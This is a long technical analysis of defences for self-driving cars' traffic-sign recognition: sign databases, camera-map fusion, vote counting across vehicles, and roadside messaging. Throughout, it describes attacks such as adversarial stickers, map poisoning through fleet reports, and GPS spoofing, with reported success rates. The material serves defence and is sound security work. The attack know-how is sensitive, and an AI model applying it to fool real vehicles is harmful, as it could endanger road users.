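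Automatic checks can find map entries that break a rule. In *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) built lane-level maps of four German cities from official data, then deliberately inserted defects. Their checks found every type of inserted defect, without false alarms. But these defects were errors in the road's shape, connections or height, and changing a speed limit from 30 to 50 km/h creates no such error. Another rule could flag a limit of 120 km/h on a residential street, but it would accept 50 km/h.

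Restricting who can edit is a stronger barrier. To enter a false D-TRO, an attacker would have to take over the account of an authority or one of its suppliers, or deceive a member of their staff. The restriction also prevents a driver who notices an error from correcting it directly.

An attacker can poison a map that is updated from car reports without having access to the database. A sticker that makes one car miss a stop sign may have the same effect on every car with the same camera software. The cars' errors are then no longer independent, and 30 passes could produce 30 matching reports that the sign has gone. If the server deletes entries based only on the number of such reports, it will remove the sign, and the database will no longer protect cars from the sticker.

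An appearing attack could add a false sign to the database in the same way. This may be easier than using a hiding attack, since appearing attacks have worked much better on production cars. The attacker would have to leave the pattern in place until enough vehicles had passed.

The map company can make both attacks harder by requiring reports from vehicles with different camera systems. It can also ask for an image and have a person check it, or wait for a matching official record. An image is especially useful when vehicles report that a sign has been removed, because a person would see the stickered sign still standing.

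All of these checks take time, but the delay matters little for permanent signs. At the illustrative change rate of 5% a year, holding every change for 7.3 days adds only 0.1 percentage points to the share of entries that are out of date. For a 14-day roadworks limit, the same wait would last about half the time the limit is in force.

A map company could therefore review permanent changes slowly and publish temporary ones at once, marked as unconfirmed so that vehicles can give them less weight. It could also review changes more strictly when a false entry would do more harm. Deleting a stop sign or raising a speed limit should need strong evidence, while a new stop sign could appear provisionally after a few reports. An attacker could still use provisional entries to make cars brake for no reason, so these entries too should expire quickly unless further evidence confirms them.

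## Comparing a camera reading with the database

Even a complete and current sign database protects a car only if the car compares each camera reading with the right entry and responds sensibly when the two differ. Most mismatches will probably come from camera errors and ordinary changes to the road, so a car that treated every mismatch as an attack would be unusable.

### The comparison, step by step

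Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its camera software reports an 80 km/h sign. The cross-check then has six steps:

1. The car estimates its own position and heading, usually from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
2. It places the sign. If the sign appears 40 metres away and 4 degrees to the right, it stands about 3 metres to the right of the car's path.
3. It looks up the database entries for that road and direction of travel.
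4. It compares the sign with the entries. It also goes through the entries ahead and checks whether the camera has found each of those signs.
5. If the camera and the database differ, it works out which is more likely to be right.
6. It acts, for example by keeping its speed, braking or warning the driver.

The errors in the first two steps add up. A 2-degree error in the angle shifts the estimated position of a sign 40 metres away by 1.4 metres sideways, and a 10% error in the distance shifts it by 4 metres along the road. Satellite positioning can add several more metres of error. The car therefore has to accept a match some distance from the recorded position, and the Finnish dashcam test allowed 20 metres. But a 20-metre radius can also include a sign on a parallel road or one facing the other way, so the lookup needs more than coordinates.

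Speed limits also raise a timing problem. *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, discusses it for a system that combines a camera with a map. The camera reads the sign while the car is still on the stretch of road before it, but the limit applies to the stretch after it. The car can wait a few seconds and check the map once it has entered the new stretch, or it can look up the next stretch in advance. Looking ahead is ambiguous at a fork, because the car may take either branch. Waiting works for a speed limit but not for a stop sign, because the car has to stop before passing it.

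Some signs apply only to certain lanes or vehicles. The system in *A complete system to determine the speed limit* also reads lane markings and the small plates below signs to filter out signs that don't apply. Without a step like this, every car that stays on the motorway could register a 50 km/h sign on an exit ramp as a mismatch with the database.

### DENSO's patented check

DENSO, a car-parts manufacturer, filed a patent for a check of this kind in August 2018, and the US patent office granted it two years later. Nagao and Kashani (2020), in *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals*, describe a module that compares each sign the camera software names with four databases, in this order:

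| Database | What it holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic rules | What each type of sign looks like and requires | A stop sign is red and eight-sided, with white letters |
| GPS information | Known signs at particular coordinates | A stop sign at a given latitude and longitude |
| Map information | Known signs at places on the map | The signs at a particular junction |
| Traffic customs | Regional signs and practices, and rules set by the developer | No stop signs on highways; no limit above 25 mph in residential areas |

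A sign must pass the first three checks, and also the customs check if the customs database has an entry for the car's location. If the sign passes, the car looks up the matching action, such as braking to a stop, and carries it out. If the sign fails, the car warns the driver and switches off its automated functions until a technician has serviced it.

The rules database could catch the 2017 attack without any location data, because a US speed limit sign is a white rectangle with black characters and the sign in the image was a red octagon. This works only if the car measures colour and shape separately from the network that misread the sign, and Nagao and Kashani don't explain how it would. The database would accept McAfee's taped sign, because 35 mph and 85 mph signs have the same shape and colours.

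The lookup is cruder than the six steps above. It compares the car's own coordinates with those in the entry and has no separate steps for locating the sign or checking which way it faces. At a junction where only the side road has stop signs, a false stop sign shown to a car on the main road might therefore match the entry for a side-road sign.

The most serious gap is that the check starts only after the camera software has identified a sign. If a hiding attack works, the software identifies nothing and the car never consults the databases. Closing this gap requires no new data, because the GPS database already lists the signs the camera should find. The car only needs an additional check that the camera has found those signs.

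Nagao and Kashani also describe a version that computes a matching score and accepts the sign if the score is above a threshold. The score rises with the number of matching entries, and the developer can give some databases more weight than others. This tolerates a gap in one database, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from genuine changes to signs. A genuine new stop sign at a junction would match the rules and customs databases but not the other two. A well-made counterfeit at the same spot would get the same score, whatever the weights.

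### Fixed signs as a reference

In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) drew patterns on signs in fluorescent ink, which an attacker can light with an ultraviolet lamp for just one passing car. In tests on eight sign classifiers, five common defences left the attack's success rate at 96.7% or higher. They then proposed high definition maps, the detailed maps that many self-driving systems use, as a possible defence.

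Yuan and colleagues argue that signs, unlike traffic lights, stay the same for long periods. The ink changes the camera's reading of a sign but not the map's record of it. Changing a sign generally requires approval from a traffic authority, so map companies can update their data from official announcements. The researchers accept that a car still needs its sensors for unexpected conditions and late map updates.

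This argument is sound for permanent signs, as long as authorities publish their changes in a form that map companies can use, but it is much weaker at roadworks. A map check also works particularly well against the ink attack. Cars that pass while the lamp is off read the sign correctly, so the attack is less likely than a permanent sticker to put a false entry into a map built from their reports.

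Yuan and colleagues did not test the map defence, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a map cross-check against physical patches. Existing tests of cameras combined with maps cover ordinary driving. *A complete system to determine the speed limit* reports that adding a camera improved the performance of a navigation-based system by 19%. That gain came from letting the camera correct the map, for example at temporary limits. A system tuned this way could do badly against stickers, where the map has to correct the camera.

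### The four possible outcomes

When the camera and the database agree, the reading is usually right, but agreement can't rule out an attack. Suppose an authority has lowered a limit from 50 to 30 and the database still has 50. A sticker that makes the new sign read as 50 would make the two agree. Few signs have outdated entries like this, but if the database is public, an attacker can look for them by comparing it with the road. The car also gets no warning if a sticker hides a new stop sign that the database doesn't yet list, because both sources then show nothing.

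If the camera and the database report different speed limits, the cause may be a misclassification attack, but it may equally be a genuine 30 km/h limit at roadworks on a road where the database lists 50. When the camera mistakes one type of sign for another, the car gets two mismatches. For example, if the camera reads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, the stop sign in the database is missing from the camera reading, and the speed limit in the reading is missing from the database. This is stronger evidence of a misreading than a single mismatch, because an authority rarely replaces a stop sign with a speed limit sign on the same post.

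A sign that appears only in the database may have been stolen or hidden by an attack. Workers may also have covered a stop sign because they have put up temporary traffic lights. Ordinary camera failures will cause many of these mismatches. At the 10% miss rate in the previous section's fleet simulation, a car passing 100 signs a day would get ten of them. The car can discount many by checking whether its view was blocked. A missing detection is weak evidence that something has happened to the sign if a truck was in the way, but much stronger evidence if the camera had a clear view from 50 metres down to 10.

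If the camera reads a sign that isn't in the database, the cause may be an appearing attack, but it may also be a road worker's stop sign or a permanent sign that was never recorded. With a database as incomplete as the one in the fleet simulation, about one sign in eight would cause this mismatch with no attack and no change to the road.

### Weighing the camera against the map

A car can do better than a fixed rule by taking account of how often each source is wrong. Bahlmann and colleagues did this for speed limits years before the 2017 sticker experiment, using Bayes' rule:

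P(l | x, m) ∝ p(x | l) × P(l | m)

Here l is a possible sign, x is the camera image and m is the map entry for that road. The term p(x | l) measures how well the image fits sign l, and P(l | m) is the probability of finding sign l on a road with map entry m. The car multiplies the two terms for every possible sign and chooses the sign with the highest product.

In an example from Bahlmann and colleagues, the camera looks at an 80 km/h sign with digits printed off-centre. It gives 60 a score of 0.50 and 80 a score of 0.45, so the camera alone gets the sign wrong. The map lists 80 for this motorway. The system gives a weight of 1 to the sign that agrees with the map and 0.7 to other permitted signs. Multiplying the scores by these weights gives 0.35 for 60 and 0.45 for 80, so the system chooses 80.

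With these weights, the camera's reading prevails whenever the camera scores it more than about 1.43 times as high as the sign on the map. The map can therefore correct an error when the two scores are close, but many stickers produce a confident wrong reading. If the camera scored a false sign at 0.90 and the true one at 0.05, the ratio would be 18 to 1, far too high for the map to correct.

The system would still reject a reading of 80 where the map has 50, because Bahlmann and colleagues assume that the true limit is never higher than the mapped one. They reason that the two differ mainly at roadworks, where the temporary limit is lower. This assumption fully protects against stickers that raise a limit, but it does not protect as fully against stickers that lower one. It also makes the car ignore every genuine increase until the map is updated.

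Without that assumption, we have to ask how likely it is that the limit has really gone up. In this example, which uses illustrative figures, the map lists 50 and the camera reads 80. The camera misreads a 50 sign as 80 once in 1,000 sightings and reads a real 80 sign correctly 99% of the time. If the map entry is out of date, there is a 30% chance that the new limit is 80. The table covers a million sightings of signs that the map lists as 50.

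| | 1% of entries stale | 0.1% of entries stale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs that are now 80 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Of these, read as 80 | 2,970 | 297 |
| Signs that are still 50 | 990,000 | 999,000 |
| Of these, misread as 80 | 990 | 999 |
| Probability that the 80 is real | 2,970 / 3,960 = 0.75 | 297 / 1,296 = 0.23 |

The same reading from the same camera is probably right with one database and probably wrong with the other. A wrong reading and a stale entry are equally likely explanations when about 0.34% of entries are stale. If 5% of signs change each year, as in the previous section's illustration, keeping the stale share below 0.34% would require an average update delay of less than about 25 days. *Improvement of multisensor fusion in speed limit determination by quantifying navigation reliability* similarly settles conflicts between the map and the camera by weighting the map according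 to its estimated reliability.

The calculation so far leaves out attacks. Suppose that one 50 sign in 10,000 has a sticker that makes this car read it as 80. That rate is probably pessimistic, since most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars had no effect. These stickers would add about 100 false readings to each column and lower the probabilities only slightly, to 0.73 and 0.21.

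Stickers matter much more if the car looks at the sign again. If ordinary misreadings are random and a sticker fools the camera both times, a second look corrects almost all the ordinary misreadings but none of those caused by stickers. About one ordinary misreading out of 1,000 remains, along with all 100 or so from stickered signs. The probability that the 80 is real rises to 0.97 with the staler database and 0.74 with the fresher one. With the fresher database, the car would reject the reading after one look but accept it after two. Almost all the false readings it then accepted would come from stickers.

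When the camera reading disagrees with the database, the car needs evidence that a sticker doesn't affect, such as an official record of a change to the sign or reports from vehicles that passed before the sticker went up. More frames from the same camera can't resolve the disagreement because they show the same sticker.

### Choosing a response

The car should sometimes drive by the less probable limit, because one mistake can do more harm than the other. If there is a 0.75 probability that the 80 is real, the car should still keep to 50 if driving at 80 in a 50 zone is more than three times as bad as driving at 50 in an 80 zone. It probably is, since keeping to 50 adds only 27 seconds per kilometre, while a car doing 80 past houses has more than two and a half times the kinetic energy it would have at 50. But driving well below the limit on a fast road has its own risks, so the ratio depends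 on the place.

The table compares three simple responses in three situations.

| Response | Sticker makes a 50 sign read as 80 | Roadworks limit of 30 where the map has 50 | False 5 km/h limit on a motorway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the map | Keeps to 50 | Passes the workers at 50 | Keeps its speed |
| Take the lower limit | Keeps to 50 | Slows to 30 | Brakes almost to a stop |
| Slow down and look again | Slows, then may accept 80 | Slows, then accepts 30 | Slows in fast traffic, then may accept 5 |

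Taking the lower limit is the best single rule for most roads. An attacker can use it to make cars brake, but setting a minimum limit for each type of road would reduce the danger. Bahlmann and colleagues' rules for Germany allow no limit below 60 km/h on a motorway, so their system would reject the false limit of 5. An attacker could still show a false 60, and the rule would also reject a genuine limit of 40 at motorway roadworks.

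Slowing down helps if the cause is glare, a passing truck or a blurred image. But a closer view can help the attacker, because several of the stickers and pictures in earlier sections worked only at short range. The car should therefore keep its readings from farther away and compare them with the later ones, instead of relying only on the closest view.

A stop sign that appears only in the database needs a different rule. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, which is almost the whole distance at which production cars detected clean stop signs. If it waits for the camera, it will have to brake hard. It can check the database much earlier and prepare to stop before the sign is in view. Stopping at a junction that no longer has a stop sign delays the car by a few seconds and carries some risk of a rear-end collision, but driving through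 one whose sign someone has stolen or covered with a sticker could kill people.

Warning the driver works well against stickers because most stickers don't fool people. But the driver needs time to look, and will soon ignore a warning that is usually wrong. Handing over control takes even longer. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) cites an average driver reaction time of more than two seconds. At 80 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in two seconds, so a handover that begins when the camera first reads a sign 50 metres away ends almost at the sign. Neither response is possible in a vehicle with nobody ready to drive.

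### Disabling the car until service

DENSO's response to a mismatch goes further than any of these. The car's automated functions stay off until a technician has serviced the car, and the patent's main claim includes an alert to the driver that an unauthorised device has modified the vehicle.

Taking the recognition software out of use until someone has repaired it is a reasonable precaution against the attack Nagao and Kashani describe, which involves tampering with the car's system rather than putting a sticker on a sign. The attacker plugs a device into the car's diagnostic port, hides malicious instructions on a CD or gets in through a wireless connection, and then corrupts the recognition software or its training data. The car could then misread other signs wherever it goes.

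If a sticker or an outdated database entry caused the mismatch, the technician would find no fault in the car, and it could lose its automated functions again on the way home. If a car reads 100 signs a day and one in 1,000 differs from the database, it would need servicing every ten days on average, or every day if one in 100 differs. The developer rules could make this worse, because a residential street with a genuine 30 mph limit would break the example rule that allows no more than 25.

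An attacker could also exploit the response. A sticker on one busy road could disable every car that misreads it, perhaps thousands in a day if the system were common. Each car would then have a fault that lasted until it could be seen at a garage, whereas the misreading alone would have lasted seconds. Any wrong label that failed the check would work, even if it wasn't dangerous. A false sign on the back of a van could disable cars along its whole route. This threat is more realistic than one that depended on hiding attacks, because appearing attacks have already worked in most runs on two production cars.

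A better design would let a single mismatch affect only how the car handles that sign, and treat repeated mismatches on unrelated roads as evidence of a problem in the car. If each sign had an independent 1% chance of an innocent mismatch, three or more mismatches among ten signs would occur by chance about once in 9,000 groups of ten. A car that read 100 signs a day would get one such false alarm roughly every two and a half years, which drivers might tolerate. The signs would have to be on different roads, because one set of roadworks can easily cause three mismatches in a row.

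### Position errors

All these comparisons assume that the car has looked up the right place. Recent experience with speed limiters in the United States shows what can happen when it hasn't. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that several states passed laws in 2025 requiring the devices for repeat offenders. The limiters find the current limit from satellite positioning and a digital map, then restrict the engine.

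The Polish outlet Interia, in *GPS pomylił drogę i auto nie chciało przyspieszyć. Nowa kara dla piratów*, relays reports that positioning errors placed cars on a neighbouring street with a much lower limit. In its example, the device assigns a car on a 65 mph motorway to a parallel 35 mph road, and the car then struggles to accelerate in fast traffic.

These cases involve no attacker, and the map may be accurate. A camera could help, because a 65 mph sign beside the road would conflict with the map's 35 mph entry. But a car that always followed the map after a mismatch would make the same mistake as the limiter. Before choosing between the two limits, the car should check whether another road within its margin of position error has an entry that matches the sign.

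### Position spoofing

In position spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite-navigation signals so that the car looks up the wrong place. Shen and colleagues explain that civilian GPS signals have no authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a fake signal that is stronger than the real one. They cite a price of $223 for a basic spoofer. Criminals already use the technique on US roads, according to *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), an account reposted by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for alternatives to GPS.

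GPS spoofing can create mismatches by making the car appear to be on a road with different signs. It can also hide them. An attacker who has made a 50 sign read as 80 could make the car appear to be on a nearby road where 80 is correct, and the cross-check would then confirm the false reading. A randomly chosen position would soon conflict with the road the car is actually on. Zeng, Liu and colleagues studied how to avoid such conflicts when spoofing a driver's navigation system (*All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*), and an attacker could choose a false position to fit the signs in the same way.

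Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) tested GPS spoofing on a moving autonomous vehicle. Because US law restricts GPS transmissions, its team put a box over the vehicle's antenna that received the real signal, altered it and passed it on. *Legal Over-the-Air Spoofing of GPS and the Resulting Effects on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the team could shift the vehicle's GPS position by up to about ten metres at a time. The vehicle steered the other way to compensate, so the team could make it change lanes or drive off the road. A ten-metre shift would not by itself defeat a 20-metre match radius, but it could be enough to put a car's GPS position on a parallel service road.

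Regulus Cyber, a security company, carried out the best-known demonstration on a production car in 2019. Help Net Security's *Research shows Tesla Model 3 and Model S are vulnerable* describes a Model 3 following a route automatically, three miles before its exit. When the spoofing began, the car behaved as if the exit were 500 feet away. It slowed abruptly, signalled and turned off the main road, and the driver took over too late to prevent the turn.

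In response to earlier Regulus research on the Model S, Tesla said that spoofing had minimal effects and posed no safety risk, and that drivers could override the automated functions at any time. Regulus answered that the Model 3 had left the road, and that relying on the driver amounted to admitting that the automation was unsafe under attack. After the Model 3 test, Tesla dismissed Regulus's statements as product marketing.

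RNTF's *Spoofing a Tesla* (2019) reproduces Ars Technica's criticism that Regulus had fixed an antenna to the car's roof and wired it in. Ars Technica accepted that the same effect was possible without the wires, but said that trying it would have been irresponsible and probably illegal. The test is therefore good evidence of how the car responds to a false position, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could impose one. RNTF discloses that Regulus is a corporate member.

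WardsAuto's *Inside the Growing Threat of GPS Spoofing* adds that the demonstration showed how spoofing could make the car enforce an incorrect speed limit. This would be the closest result to a failed sign lookup, but Help Net Security's detailed account does not mention it.

#### Combining several position sensors

Many self-driving systems protect themselves by combining satellite positions with motion sensors and lidar. They usually do this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its movement and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension:

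new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K = P / (P + R)

P and R are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement, expressed as variances. If P is 0.01 square metres and R is 0.09, K is 0.1, so a false GPS reading 50 cm to the left moves the estimate by only 5 cm. Many systems also ignore a measurement if its squared distance from the prediction, divided by P + R, exceeds 3.84. With these numbers, the filter would discard any reading more than 62 cm from the prediction.

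Shen and colleagues tested the position-estimating software in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that already carried passengers in China. In 71% of cases, even their strongest attack moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm. An attacker must move it by more than 90 cm to send a car off the road and 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane.

But the filter sometimes became less certain of its prediction. When this happens, K rises and the estimate follows the false signal more closely. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the filter discards the correct lidar measurements as outliers, and the error then grows exponentially. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that follows the car, waits for the filter to become less certain and then increases the false offset. On six recordings of real drives, with the best settings and up to two minutes per attack, its success rates were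 at least 97% for pushing the car off the road and 91.3% for pushing it into oncoming traffic. When the researchers had to find the settings in advance, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that acceleration and high-speed cruising make these systems more vulnerable. By timing the attack to the car's motion, they raised the off-road success rate from 59.5% to 82% and the wrong-way rate from 45.5% to 73.5%. The attacker also no longer needed to follow the car in another vehicle.

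These results are alarming, but they don't directly measure the risk to a sign lookup. A shift of 2.4 metres would rarely change which entry a car finds. If the car steers by the same position estimate, it could leave the road long before the error reached tens of metres, and an attacker who can cause that has little need for a sticker. The lookup is more exposed in a car that steers by its cameras and uses satellite positioning only for the map, because the car could stay in its lane while looking up signs on another road.

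#### Detecting false positions

A car can check for fake satellite signals by measuring the direction they come from. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a roadside spoofer transmits from one place. A prototype described in ESA's *Final Presentation "Cybersecure GNSS for Autonomous Mobility"* (2025) uses several antennas to compare each signal's direction with the satellite's reported position. In open surroundings, it detected more than 95% of attacks, with false alarms below 5%. Detection took up to five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. The car could pass a sign in that time, so it should recheck recent database lookups after an alarm.

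Another approach compares the satellite positions with the car's movement. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a system that identifies the car's current manoeuvre from the front camera and the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. It then checks whether the satellite positions imply a different manoeuvre, such as a turn when the car is going straight. The test attacks included false turns, a frozen position while the car kept moving, and a slowly drifting position while the car stood still. The method would probably miss a steady shift to a parallel road, because the manoeuvres on both roads would be the same.

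A car can detect that kind of shift from the signs it sees. If it has placed itself on the wrong road in its map, it will keep seeing signs that the map lacks and missing signs that the map lists. After several such mismatches, the car should stop using the database until it has confirmed its position by other means. It should also confirm its position before concluding that its camera software is faulty, because a corrupted model and a false position can produce the same mismatches.

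## Using sign reports from other vehicles

When the camera and the database disagree, a car can check what other vehicles have read on the same sign. Their reports help only if the sticker hasn't fooled those vehicles too and the senders are honest.

### Databases, direct messages and roadside broadcasts

| Arrangement | Who supplies the sign's content | Effect of a sticker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared database | Vehicles that passed over previous days or weeks | None on reports from before the sticker went up |
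| Direct messages | Vehicles nearby at that moment | Can fool the sender and the receiver alike |
| Roadside broadcast | The road operator | None, because no camera reads the sign |

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign at noon, and two cars approach it five minutes later. The first car's camera misses the sign, and the car radios this to the one behind. The second car's camera misses it too, so the two readings match but are both wrong. A database built from that morning's reports would still list the stop sign, and a transmitter at the junction would still announce it because the road operator programmed its content.

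Direct messages between vehicles are more useful than the database for a temporary sign that went up ten minutes ago, because the database won't list it yet. They also help when a truck blocks one car's view of a sign that another car can see.

### What a digital signature proves

A sender signs a message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the message on the way. A certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine vehicle or roadside unit.

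A valid signature proves that the message came from someone holding a certified key and arrived unaltered, but not that the sender's camera read the sign correctly. A car that misses a stickered stop sign will send a wrong report with a valid signature.

A signature also doesn't stop deliberate lies. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who controls a vehicle can alter its data before the software puts the data into a protected message, so the protection covers the false data.

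The signed part of each message also has to include a time and a place. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine 40 km/h message at roadworks and replay it on an open motorway.

A sign report signed by the road operator is stronger evidence than one signed by a passing car, because the operator decides which sign is posted and doesn't need a camera to read it. The operator's report can still be wrong if someone enters the wrong limit or leaves a transmitter running after the roadworks have ended.

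### In-vehicle signage and collective perception

Europe has separate standard messages for signs and for objects on the road. The international standards body ISO (2016) defines in-vehicle signage as a service that sends road and traffic information, including the content of electronic signs, from roadside infrastructure to vehicles and personal devices. ISO confirmed this specification in February 2026.

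The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Automotive Requirements for the Infrastructure to Vehicle Information (IVI) Service* (2024) sets out what carmakers need from these messages. Each message describes a relevance zone, where the sign applies, and a detection zone before it, where the driver should learn about the sign. The detection zone is 800 to 2,000 metres long, and the sender repeats the message every half second. A car at 120 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover 800 metres, so it can receive the message 48 times if it stays in radio range. Production cars, by comparison, detected clean signs from about 50 metres away.

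The stated position of a sign may be at most 3 metres off along the road, much less than the 20-metre match radius in the Finnish dashcam test. The message can also specify which lanes the sign applies to, and this would help a car ignore a speed limit meant only for an exit ramp.

However, these requirements cover only highways, so they exclude stop signs at ordinary junctions, the target of the best-known sticker attacks. They also leave out lane markings and small panels with text in a local language, so a car could receive a speed limit without the text specifying when it applies.

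*Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, is the standard that vehicles and roadside units use to share objects their sensors have detected, such as vehicles, pedestrians, animals and other things a car might hit. The message gives each object's position and the time of detection, and can add its speed, size and type. It isn't designed to report what a road sign shows, such as a speed limit of 50.

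It lets a sender describe the region its sensors covered, which would be worth copying for sign reports. Without that description, a receiver can't tell whether a car that reports no stop sign had a clear view of the spot or was behind a bus.

ETSI expects that enough independent, honest sources may expose manipulated data. But the standard makes checking the content of received messages optional and doesn't specify how many sources are enough.

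#### Deployment in 2026

By January 2026, road operators had installed about 5,900 roadside units, 3,900 of them on the trans-European transport network (the EU's main routes), according to the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026). Services covered 32,700 km of that network, including 12,000 km with only cellular coverage.

That leaves 20,700 km with roadside units, or one unit for every 5.3 km on average. Short-range radio usually reaches about a kilometre at most, so a car will often be out of range. This matters little for permanent signs, because a unit can describe signs further ahead and the car can store the list. The figures include all cooperative services, so a road counted as covered may not have in-vehicle signage.

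Some countries have also put transmitters on roadworks trailers and on maintenance and emergency vehicles. These could supply temporary speed limits, the largest gap in a sign database, because a trailer can broadcast the limit as soon as the crew switches on the transmitter.

Sharing what sensors detect is less advanced. The European Commission places it in the next generation of services, which a 2024–2027 project is meant to prepare. In November 2024, ETSI published *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification*, which sets out tests of whether different makers' equipment can exchange messages of this kind.

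Progress also differs between countries. Ireland is still piloting in-vehicle signage over short-range radio and cellular networks, according to Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *Ireland's National Cooperative ITS (C-ITS) Pilot*. The EU has no binding common specification because the European Parliament and the Council rejected one in 2019. The EU's current legal definition requires cooperative services to use "secured and trusted messages", and some countries have concluded that their own services don't qualify. A carmaker therefore has to check in each country whether its cars can verify who sent a message.

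### The driver-updated database in bAdvertisement

Nassi and colleagues, who fooled a Mobileye device with a printed lottery advertisement, list a distributed database of signs' locations and contents as one possible defence. Drivers' own vehicles would keep it up to date, and a car would check each sign it detects against what other cars had reported. The researchers describe the idea in a single paragraph and did not build or test it.

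They also object that an attacker could submit false reports to the database, since it depends on input from other drivers. Position spoofing could also make it return wrong results, and the car would need a sustained internet connection.

An attacker could deceive the database more easily with a fixed false sign than with a moving one. If the advertisement is on the back of a bus, cars report a 30 km/h limit at a different place every few seconds, so the reports never build up at one location and the database wouldn't record a sign. Reports of a fixed billboard do build up, which leads to the map poisoning described earlier.

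A car with a spoofed position looks up the wrong entries, as in the attacks described earlier, and also files its own reports in the wrong place. It could read a real 80 km/h sign correctly but report it on a residential street, without any sticker or deliberately false report. The server can limit this damage by requiring reports from several cars on different days before it accepts a sign, since an attacker is unlikely to spoof them all.

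The need for a connection is the weakest of the three objections. A car can download sign data for a whole region in advance, and permanent signs change so slowly that a week offline makes little difference. A week offline would matter much more for temporary signs.

Occasional lost messages aren't a serious problem for roadside broadcasts either. In a Finnish road trial, 90% to 98% of safety messages arrived when the sender transmitted ten per second, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025). Missing a few doesn't matter much if a car receives the same message dozens of times, but repetition can't make up for a long stretch with no coverage.

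Nassi and colleagues also suggest printing a QR code on every real sign, containing the sign's content, location and authentication data. Cars would ignore any sign without a valid code. The researchers object that if an attacker spoofs a car's position, the car could accept a code that belongs to another place. A simpler attack is to put plain tape over the code on a stop sign, which would make cars ignore the sign.

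### When every car makes the same mistake

Suppose five cars pass a stickered sign and a server accepts whatever most of them report. The sticker has a 20% chance of fooling each car, and the five outcomes are independent. The majority is wrong if the sticker fools three, four or five cars:

P = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The vote cuts the error from 20% to 5.8%. But if all five cars run the same model and the sticker fools either all of them or none, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single car.

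Real cases probably fall in between. The last column of the table shows the case where half of all stickers affect every car alike and the other half affect each car independently.

| Cars voting | Independent errors | Shared errors | Half and half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 20% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 20% | 10.2% |

In the mixed case, the error cannot fall below 10% however many cars vote, and going from 5 cars to 15 lowers it by less than three percentage points.

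A majority vote among cars can be less reliable than a single car's reading. If a sticker has an 80% chance of fooling each car, independently of the others, it has a 94% chance of fooling a majority of five. A vote improves on a single reading only when each car is more likely to be right than wrong.

The 20% is illustrative, but there is evidence that cars of the same model fail on the same signs. In Wang and colleagues' tests of production cars, each combination of car, sign and sticker gave the same result on every run. If that pattern holds, reports from five cars of the same model add little to a report from one.

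### Reports that are less likely to share an error

#### Different camera models

A server should count camera systems as well as cars. Suppose three of the five cars use system A, one uses B and one uses C, and the sticker has an independent 20% chance of fooling each system. If it fools A, all three cars using A misread the sign and form a majority, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single car. Giving each system one vote lowers this to 10.4%, and using a different system in each of the five cars would lower it to 5.8%.

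A car's brand is a poor guide to this, because one supplier may sell the same camera to several carmakers. Different systems can also share weaknesses. For example, Ma and colleagues' logo-like pictures fooled even detectors that were not used to compute them. The true error for an attack like that would be much higher than 10.4%.

#### Different angles and times

Many stickers work only from certain distances or in certain light. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked best in sunshine, for example, while the infrared attack fails in bright daylight. Ten reports from one sunny afternoon are therefore weaker evidence about a sign than ten reports spread over a day and a night.

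Cars in the same lane approach a sign along almost the same line, so they see it from nearly the same angles. A truck's higher camera or a car in another lane may add a little variety. The sign's shape may also help, because a stop sign is octagonal from behind too, and a sticker on the front doesn't change that. A car leaving the junction could report the octagon if its software were trained to recognise the backs of signs.

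#### Reports from before the sticker

A sticker put up today can't have caused an error in a report from last week. Older reports are therefore the best evidence for detecting a new sticker, but the worst for identifying a new sign, which they also predate.

Suppose cars pass a sign at a steady rate, and a server keeps the last 30 days of their reports and accepts the reading given in most of them. If a sticker fools every car from today on, the server will accept the false reading after 15 days. If the authority changes the limit today, the server will also take 15 days to accept the new limit. Keeping reports for longer would protect against stickers for longer, but it would delay genuine changes by the same amount.

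The server can tell stickers from real changes more reliably if it splits the history by camera system. Say systems A, B and C have all read a sign as 50 for months. On Tuesday, A starts to read it as 80 while B and C still read 50. If the authority had raised the limit, all three readings should have changed. This suggests a sticker that fools only A, and the server could send someone to look at the sign. If a sticker has an independent 20% chance of fooling each system, it has only a 0.8% chance of fooling all three and looking like a real change.

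A faulty software update could also change A's readings while B's and C's stay the same. But it would affect readings of signs across the whole country on the same day, whereas a sticker affects only one sign.

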